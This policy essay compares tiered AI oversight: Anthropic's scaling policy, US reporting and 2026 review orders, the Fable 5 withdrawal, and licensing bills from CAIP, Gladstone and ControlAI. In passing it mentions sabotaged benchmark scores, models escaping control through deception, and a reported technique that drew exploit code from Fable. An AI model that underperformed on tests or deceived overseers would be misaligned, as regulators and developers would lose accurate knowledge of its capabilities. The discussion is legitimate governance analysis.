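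Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ widely. One threshold covers models that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that the industry secure such models at about RAND's second-highest level, while its own plan promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses, along with advice to policymakers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

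The promise to pause became much narrower. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
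- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It must then match or exceed their precautions.

Neither commitment applies in the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases. It defends the change by arguing that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be right, but the 2023 policy was meant to exclude this kind of reasoning.

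Anthropic also added a requirement that it publish a risk report every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. A separate roadmap sets public safety goals. Anthropic calls these goals nonbinding and grades its own progress. In October 2026, for instance, it announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met a goal for finding jailbreaks almost three months ahead of schedule.

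### Who measures, decides and amends

A legal tier applies to a company whether or not it agrees, but under these voluntary schemes the developer runs the tests, interprets the results and can change the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company created to help hold it to its public mission. Each year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgments about risk were right.

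Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much discretion developers have over their own safety levels. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July wording excludes steady progress, even if it would have been far slower without AI, because Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The August risk report assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the second revision, whereas a company in a legal tier could not rewrite the threshold a week before an assessment.

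The nonprofit evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Readers cannot check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative.

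On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 30 November 2026). The 2023 policy would have required something close to this. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay in which chief executive Dario Amodei disclosed the pause, described the company's actions as voluntary first steps that he hoped to formalize. The current policy lets Anthropic end the pause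 when it likes, unless one of the two competitor situations applies.

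## What did reporting-only tiers in United States policy require?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the largest developers to report to the Commerce Department, rather than letting them decide how much to tell the government. The requirement applied to any company whose model passed a threshold. The company did not need permission to train or release the model, whatever its reports contained.

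*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) called the models in this tier "dual-use foundation models". It defined them as foundation models with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses that performed very well at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health, or that could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples were helping with weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks on many kinds of target, and escaping human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so one that could design a pathogen met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

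In the meantime, the duty to report depended on interim compute thresholds of 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Model A, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, used about a sixteenth of the general threshold, so its developer would not have had to report it. If the same model had been trained mainly on DNA and protein sequences, it would have used 63 times the biological threshold. Model B, at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, exceeded the general threshold. Its developer would have had to report before training began because the order also covered plans.

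### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order required developers to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, and what the company had done in response

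The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already done relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of a model to influence events.

Anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. At that speed a cluster performs 10^26 operations in about 12 days, or a month at a realistic 40% of the peak, so officials would have learned from these reports where someone could train a model like Model B. The cluster of 100,000 H100 chips that trains Model B in about two months has a peak of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision, just under the threshold. The chips run about twice as fast at 8-bit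 precision, which would put the same cluster well over it.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defense. The order directed Commerce to use this authority, as Mayer Brown explained in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The Act makes willful refusal a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, so the administration could make reporting compulsory without a new law.

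### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed turning the interim arrangement into a regular reporting schedule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the lower one for biological models. The bureau knew of no more than 15 companies that the rule would affect.

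| | Order's interim terms, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Above 10^26 operations | Any training run above 10^26 |
| Biological models | Above 10^23 operations | No separate threshold |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, in one data center | Above 10^20 operations per second, with faster networking |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

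*BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes a two-step procedure. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run or cluster above the thresholds. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's first set of questions and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions would cover the three subjects in the order and anything else about a model's safety, reliability or risks to national security.

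Suppose Model B's developer planned to start training on 1 March. The notice due the previous 15 July would cover plans only up to mid-January, so the run would first appear in the notice due on 15 October. Officials would then have more than four months to ask questions and read the answers before training began.

Most of the political opposition concerned the legal basis. Critics, many of them Republicans, argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, and that Biden was stretching it into permanent oversight of commercial software. That objection has some force because, although questions about the size and location of computing clusters resemble an ordinary survey of industrial capacity, the government also asked whether a chatbot might deceive its operators. Reporting would also have created a security risk by gathering the leading developers'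 training plans and security arrangements in one office, an obvious target for spies.

Commerce never finished the rule. The Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order". Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, with a single line in Executive Order 14148, according to a U.S. Code note reproduced by Counsel Stack.

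### The case for and against reporting alone

Reporting places little burden on anyone. A handful of very rich companies answer questions about work they are already doing, and no product is delayed. It also lets officials learn about an industry before they write rules for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the information would be vital for making sure that models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for foreign adversaries to misuse. Reporting also gives a government months to prepare for a dangerous model that it would otherwise first hear about from the news.

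However, neither the order nor the proposed rule gave Commerce any power to act on what it learned. If Model B's developer had reported that the model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, officials could have asked more questions but could not have blocked its release. Under the interim terms, companies had to report the results of tests they had conducted, so a company that tested less had less to report. The Defense Production Act protects confidential business information, so the public and outside researchers would have seen little of what companies reported.

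Reporting can also be part of a larger scheme. The Center for AI Policy's bill, for example, combined registration for medium-concern models with licensing for more dangerous ones.

A House bill of June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities. A statute has the advantage over Biden's order that a president could not cancel it on the first day in office. But a duty to report dangerous capabilities works well only alongside a duty to test, because a company discovers them only if it looks for them, whereas it always knows roughly how much compute it has used. State laws that require incident reports have a different limit, because those reports come after something has gone wrong.

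### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A draft executive order would reportedly have asked developers for up to 90 days of access. Trump withdrew the draft on 21 May over concerns about competition with China, and the version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

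*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, created a tier called the "covered frontier model", whose threshold is secret. It directs officials to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organizations that get a model early. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

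A capability test improves on Biden's 2023 order in one respect, because it could include a small model that hacks well and exclude a huge one that doesn't. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) called a government benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, but described the voluntary process as a drawback. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses could fall outside the tier, whereas Biden's definition covered both dangers.

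The order does not define this tier by compute, and the passing score is classified. Nobody outside the process can therefore tell whether Model A or Model B belongs in it, and their developers would have to ask.

The framework was ready in early August, but the White House did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. If the developers of A and B released the weights, both models would be exempt, even though the developers would permanently lose control of them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, noted that the exclusion also seems to cover the Chinese open models that most worry US officials.

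During the review, a company must reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access and limit its employees' use of it. This goes beyond Biden's order, which did not restrict companies' internal use of unreleased models. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

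### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those it employed, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model,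 according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The government withdrew Fable because researchers at Amazon reported a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including older and weaker ones, and all eight could do it. If that is right, the government withdrew a model over a capability that its competitors' customers already had. Anthropic had a strong interest in presenting the case this way, though, and the government published no evidence of its own.

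On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic give Mythos to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter from Secretary Howard Lutnick that Fortune (2026) quoted. Commerce lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming requests more often.

The settlement brought back a reporting duty, this time for one company. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Trump's officials obtained this duty after stopping the model, whereas Biden's officials had a reporting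 duty but no power to stop a model.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

### The September accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

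The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies set them for four of its central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

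The accord has no tiers or thresholds. It applies to the companies that signed it, so it would apply to a signatory that had trained Models A and B regardless of the compute used. It would not apply to a startup that had trained Model B but had not signed. Hiring an auditor also does not necessarily mean that the government learns the auditor's findings, whereas even the 2023 order would have required companies to report red-team results to the government.

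### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest argument that it does, in work for the center and in Lawfare. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in Lawfare, lists what remains unknown because of the secrecy, including which models the framework covers. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He also argues that OpenAI could hardly treat a request for delay as optional after the government had shut down Anthropic's models.

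Some commentators on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as effectively an involuntary preapproval system. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Fortune that the result looked far more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) was more favorable. It praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing but warned that secret benchmarks and federal decisions could still become gatekeeping that favors established companies.

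The argument fits GPT-5.6 best. OpenAI held back the general release of a finished model until officials approved it, which is how licensing works in practice. Fable is a weaker example because the government acted three days after its release, which is closer to a product recall. All the evidence comes from three models at two companies in less than four weeks. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials have since treated other models the same way.

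The law also gives companies more protection than "licensing" implies. A Just Security analysis argues that the administration could not create a mandatory permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That may be true of a general permit rule, but a lawsuit would not have helped Anthropic much in June, because its models were offline for less than three weeks and the case could easily have taken longer.

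Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argued that federal procurement can impose a mandate even though the order disclaims one. An agency could, for instance, buy only from developers that submit their models for review, a condition that a company with large government contracts would find hard to refuse.

The arrangement lacks most of what makes a license predictable. AI developers cannot look up the threshold for a covered frontier model the way laboratories can look up the select agent list. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June shutdown the worst version of licensing, because it came after release and followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

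It is reasonable to argue for keeping the tests secret, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a published list of dangerous hacking skills would help attackers. But those reasons don't explain why the government must also hide the procedure, the deadlines and the rules for choosing trusted partners.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* treats any trigger, whether a published number or a classified assessment, as a way to select models for closer examination. That examination would include tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for significant changes after training. The government could select models using a published compute threshold and keep the tests classified. Model B's developer would then know from its own records that it had to report the model. Officials would still miss Model A unless they also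 had a way to identify smaller models that had become dangerous.

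## How would safety advocates' licensing bills grade models?

A licensing law would let officials block a model, a power that Biden's reporting rules lacked. Most proposals for such a law are outlines of a few pages, but the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) drafted a complete bill in 2024, so we can work out what its tiers would have required of a particular model.

### Licensing proposals in 2023

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). Gary Marcus, a professor who testified at the same hearing, suggested something closer to drug approval, in which a developer would have to show that a program's benefits outweigh its harms. The hearing did not settle how to grade models. One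 idea was to ask whether a program could create new biological agents, but the law firm Pillsbury noted that it would be up to Congress or the agency to define the categories.

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that licensing made sense only for the riskiest activities, where lighter rules looked inadequate, and could be excessive for the models of the time. They also distinguished a license to deploy a model from a license to develop one. Most risky industries need something like a deployment license, but someone can steal a model before its release, so a deployment license alone might come too late.

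Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a short framework that September. According to the text in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. The framework therefore grouped model abilities with product uses, which EU law treats separately. It gave no compute figure. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The bill that he and Hawley introduced in 2025 instead relies on government testing.

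Support for licensing went beyond OpenAI and the two senators. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approval rules for AI, reports that RAND head Jason Matheny told the Senate that the country needed a licensing regime and guarantees of security before deployment. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed legal tiers named after Anthropic's safety levels. Developers of ASL-2 models would register and undergo government audits, and the threshold for ASL-3 would be 10^26 FLOP.

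### The four concern levels in the 2024 bill

CAIP posted its draft Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 in March and announced it on 9 April. The bill had no congressional sponsor at release. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), CAIP offered it to congressional offices as model legislation to use in part or in full. The announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), presented permits, hardware monitoring, liability and emergency powers as one package under a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration.

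The president would appoint the head of the agency, with Senate confirmation. Senior staff could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. These details come from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *RTFB*, which goes through the bill section by section and quotes its definitions.

| Concern level | Capabilities | Initial test | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None likely to pose a major security risk | Below 10^24 FLOP | None |
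| Medium | A small chance of acquiring one that could | 10^24 FLOP or more | Registered training plan and monthly tests |
| High | At least one that could, or abilities at or very near the frontier | 80% on any listed benchmark | Separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months | None | For the agency to write within 30 months |

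The compute threshold counts only the final training run, so a developer would not include compute used for synthetic data, which the EU guidelines do count. The threshold of 10^24 FLOP is still low. A model with about 11 billion parameters would reach it if trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Model A was.

A model below the bill's compute threshold counts as low-concern whatever it can do, at least until the agency changes the rule. Biden's order would have covered a biology model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but CAIP's bill would have imposed no duties on its developer.

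A developer of a medium-concern model must register before training. The registration includes who is training the model, where, for what purpose, the maximum compute, and the model's final benchmark scores. Mowshowitz found it strange to ask for final scores before training has begun. The developer then tests the model every month. If it scores 80% on any listed benchmark, it becomes a high-concern model, and the developer must stop training and report to the agency.

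A model is of high concern if it has a dangerous capability or if it is among the best available, on the theory that nobody yet understands the risks of such models. Under the second test, a harmless model would need permits while it was near the frontier and could drop back to medium concern once competitors had overtaken it. This goes further than Anderljung and colleagues, who wanted licensing only where evidence suggested a risk of large-scale harm.

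### Permits and scoring

The four permits cover different stages of a high-concern model's life, and each is narrow:

- A hardware permit covers a specific collection of chips, so a company that substantially expands its cluster must apply again.
- A training permit covers one system and the features its developer declared in advance.
- A weights permit allows the holder to possess one particular set of weights.
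- A deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specific set of users.

Systems that already existed when the law passed would be exempt. For other systems, a panel of three officials, whom the bill calls AI Judges, would review each application. The agency would choose the officials at random, and private technical evaluators would assist them. The panel would have 60 days, though the bill allows for staff shortages at the agency. It could approve the application, reject it, attach conditions or ask for changes. A company that lost could appeal to a fixed board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

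Panels score applications against rubrics. For a training permit, they consider whether the developer has stated the maximum capabilities it intends the model to have, explained why these are safe, and offered a theory that predicts how the model's abilities will develop. The developer also needs a plan for responding if the predictions fail, including a full halt. For deployment, they consider evidence that the model is "robustly aligned" (reliably does what its developers intend), ways to trace and shut it down, and the risk that it could spread by itself or help someone build a biological weapon.

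The agency would also consider general factors such as liability insurance and the applicant's reputation. It would set the pass mark, decide how much each factor weighs, and update the criteria at least once a year, because the bill does not fix the pass mark or the weights. It could also require precautions such as outside audits, tests that try to break into the developer's systems, or limits on compute.

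Developers of specialized systems could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz objected that eligibility should depend on a system's underlying abilities, not its stated use. One of his readers, Jules Robins, argued in support that a model trained for a narrow task, such as predicting supply and demand, might have to learn a great deal about the world to do it well, and so end up with broad capabilities.

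By 1 September each year, the agency must review the thresholds for high concern and correct any that are inadequate. Mowshowitz pointed out that this favors stricter thresholds, since the agency doesn't have to consider whether a threshold is still necessary. Other parts of the bill also favor strictness. A court could set aside a stricter definition only if the agency had exceeded its authority or there was clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk. A reader commenting on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a forum copy of Mowshowitz's post, called the rulemaking section a one-way ratchet because the agency would have to make formal findings before relaxing a rule. The FRONTIER Act instead favors loosening rules.

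### What the extremely high-concern level adds

The bill leaves the top level largely undefined. The agency would have a year to define it and another 18 months to write the requirements for deployment. During those 18 months, developers might know that a model belonged in the top level without knowing how to get it approved. Anthropic had likewise put off defining ASL-4.

When writing the rules, the agency would have to consider whether a system's architecture is fundamentally safe and whether there are mathematical proofs that the system is robustly aligned. It would also have to consider whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate by itself, or speed up science and engineering enough to threaten national security.

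Mowshowitz answered no to all five questions for any model powerful enough to reach the top level, though he held out slim hope that a new architecture or method of proof could change that. If he is right, the top level amounts to a ban that would last until researchers find new safety methods. That may be the right policy for such models, but Congress would be voting for a ban without knowing which models it covered.

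### Model A under the bill

Model A used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the threshold for medium concern. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, over three times as much as Model A, so Model A probably would not have counted as a frontier model in 2024. Its developer would have registered the training plan but would not have needed a permit.

Suppose the developer trains the model on 2,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, which takes about three months. The model scores 71% on its best benchmark after the first month and 81% after the second. The developer must now stop. It needs permits for the cluster, the training and the weights it already has before it can continue, and another permit before release. If the panels take the full 60 days, the chips stand idle for about two-thirds of the run's planned length, unless the developer can rent them to someone else.

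This gives a developer good reason to apply for permits in advance if it expects a high score, but it also creates a temptation to do badly on the tests. Under the bill, sabotaging a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny is only a misdemeanor, with six months to a year in jail, and Mowshowitz thought it should be a felony. He also disliked the incentives for companies that skip the process, because using or improving a frontier model without applying for a permit is a misdemeanor, while training after a rejection is a felony with 10 to 25 years in prison.

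The monthly schedule works poorly on a large cluster. The 100,000-chip cluster from the first section would finish training Model A before the first monthly test was due. Requiring a test after each tenth of the planned compute would avoid this problem.

If Model A never scored 80%, it would stay at medium concern, and its developer could release it without a permit, even with open weights. Model B used 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much compute as GPT-4. In 2024 it would almost certainly have been at the frontier, and its developer would have needed all four permits.

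### Objections to the bill

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill "an outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is government action that stops people from publishing something before they do so, and American courts rarely allow it. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*, published after Altman's testimony but before the bill, had noted that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech and that it was unclear how licensing would fit with this.

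Mowshowitz replied that critics like Duffield raise false alarms about every bill, which does not answer the legal question. A better reply would distinguish between the permits. Governments already license many industrial activities, so a permit to run a large data center would not be unusual. Requiring a permit to publish model weights is much closer to restricting speech, and that part of the bill would have been the most vulnerable to a legal challenge.

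The drafters seem to have expected constitutional challenges, because they asked judges to amend any unconstitutional part so that it still reduced major security risks as far as the Constitution permits. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, took the clause to mean that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz thought it was sensible because it shows courts what Congress wanted, though he was unsure whether Congress can legally delegate that power.

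Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called CAIP's bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had ever read. He objected most to the rulemaking section, and that objection had merit. When Congress vetoes an agency's rule, the agency normally cannot reissue it in substantially the same form. Under the bill, a rule would count as different if one important threshold or consequence changed by 20%. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could reissue the rule with a threshold of 8 × 10^23. That change is smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in a developer's own estimate of its compute. Mowshowitz, who defended much of the bill, wanted this provision removed.

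He also considered 10^24 too low for the medium level. That was about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and the 100,000-chip cluster would pass it in seven hours. In the comments on *On the Gladstone Report*, his review of a similar plan by the company Gladstone AI, one reader argued for low thresholds because better training methods produce more capable models from the same compute each year, and regulators are unlikely ever to lower a threshold once they have set it. That argument works better for thresholds in a statute than for CAIP's, which the agency could lower by regulation. But the duties at medium concern are light, and in the same review Mowshowitz himself suggested starting Gladstone's second tier at 10^24.

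His larger worry was the discretion the bill gives officials. Because reputation counts toward the score and the bill sets no pass mark, a company could follow every rule and still not get a permit. Officials could shut out newcomers or, in his example, Elon Musk. A company could also spend heavily on training a model and then be unable to deploy it, for reasons it could not have predicted.

But Mowshowitz also saw a case for discretion, because companies will look for ways around fixed technical rules, and rules that could withstand a hostile developer would have to be much stricter for everyone. He would still have put more firm requirements in the bill and relied less on the score. That seems the best compromise, at least for security measures, where an official can check whether a company has done what it promised. Applicants under the bill would also know the rubrics and have a right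 of appeal, protections that Anthropic lacked when the government restricted two of its models in June 2026.

Open-weight models pose a harder problem because once a developer has published the weights, it cannot trace who uses the model, keep it out of particular countries, prevent changes or shut it down. Users can also undo the model's safety training. Mowshowitz concluded that an open-weight model would fail five of the eight considerations he counted in the deployment rubric.

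A clause in CAIP's bill tells panels to consider both the risks and the benefits of open models and to make no automatic decisions. The bill also exempts open-source applicants from fees. Mowshowitz did not see how an open model could pass any reasonable rubric for high-concern systems, and he thought open models should be illegal at that level. People who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk would draw the opposite conclusion and reject the bill. The clause leaves the choice to the panels, so the developer of a high-concern open model would have to apply to find out whether the model was legal.

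Some objections had less to do with AI. Mowshowitz asked a person with experience in politics to read the bill, and that reader found it professionally drafted but thought creating a new agency instead of using an existing one was a serious mistake. The commenter who described the ratchet counted at least 50 devices new to federal law and argued that trying so many untested ideas at once would create too many points of failure. Another commenter defended the bill's ambition, arguing that CAIP would have a serious bill ready if a disaster changed the politics of AI.

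### The 2025 bill

CAIP published a second model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April 2025. It kept a dedicated federal office, deployment permits, security rules for data centers, liability for developers and emergency powers. The main changes concerned who was covered and who checked the models (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The bill would exempt narrow AI and any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would first certify that a model had adequate safeguards, and the office would then review the audit and could demand more before issuing a permit. The emergency powers now included compensation for innocent parties.

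The spending threshold addresses the complaint that the line was too low, but it may exempt too many models. At an assumed price of $3 per hour for an H100 chip, 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million, so Model A would cost about $13 million to train and Model B about $440 million. If their developers trained nothing else, both would be exempt, although Model B would have needed four permits under the 2024 draft.

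Using outside auditors would reduce the number of experts the government had to hire. It would also create a conflict of interest if developers could choose and pay the auditors, though the office's own review would provide some protection. CAIP's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the bill as "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, but also as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. CAIP again offered the text as a template and was willing to let congressional offices split off parts of it. Senator Adam Schiff has since proposed his own licensing bill.

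### Gladstone AI's tiers

CAIP wrote that its 2024 bill corresponded to one part of *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall 2024), a plan that Gladstone AI prepared for the State Department but that does not represent the department's views. The plan proposed interim safeguards first, then a licensing agency with almost the same name as CAIP's, and finally an international regime. The international regime would fill a gap in CAIP's bill. Another reader of Mowshowitz's post had complained that the bill treated America as if it were the only country with computers.

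Gladstone's example thresholds are lower than CAIP's. According to *On the Gladstone Report*, the second tier starts at 10^23 FLOP, the figure the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. Developers of second-tier models would have to run MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The third tier starts at 10^24 FLOP or a score of 70% on that test. The fourth starts at 10^25 FLOP, a level GPT-4 had already reached, and Gladstone considered models in this tier too risky to develop at present.

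Mowshowitz thought it unreasonable to ban models as powerful as ones already in use. He put the lowest realistic line for a ban at 10^27 and thought 10^28 more likely. Gladstone replied in the comments that all the numbers were only examples, meant to show how an agency could calculate consistent thresholds. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that people would treat the examples as proposals anyway.

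Gladstone bases its thresholds on a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a model equal to the current best from scratch. An agency would set its limits so that nobody could train such a model sooner without its knowledge. Gladstone's example aims for 18 months to match GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions. By the formula in the first section, that takes about 1,100 H100 chips running at 40% of peak, or fewer if the actor has found a more efficient way to train. The thresholds would depend on how much warning the government needs, which is easier to decide than the amount of compute at which models become dangerous.

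The plan would also make developers strictly liable for harm their models caused, but they could protect themselves by voluntarily entering the third tier and accepting its duties. A developer that knew its small model was dangerous would then have a reason to seek more oversight than the model's compute required.

### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, proposes three licenses that apply to different activities and do not rise in severity, although it calls the system three-tiered. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a training license above 10^25 FLOP, a compute license for data centers and cloud providers above 10^17 operations per second, and an application license for anyone who builds on a licensed model. Applications that did not significantly increase the model's capabilities would be approved automatically.

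A data center with about 100 H100 chips would reach the compute threshold, which is a thousandth of the one in Biden's order. At 40% of peak, it would need about eight years to perform 10^25 operations. The compute license would therefore apply to many operators that could not train a licensable model on their own. Licensing them makes sense if the worry is that a developer might split one training run across several small sites, but it would require many licenses.

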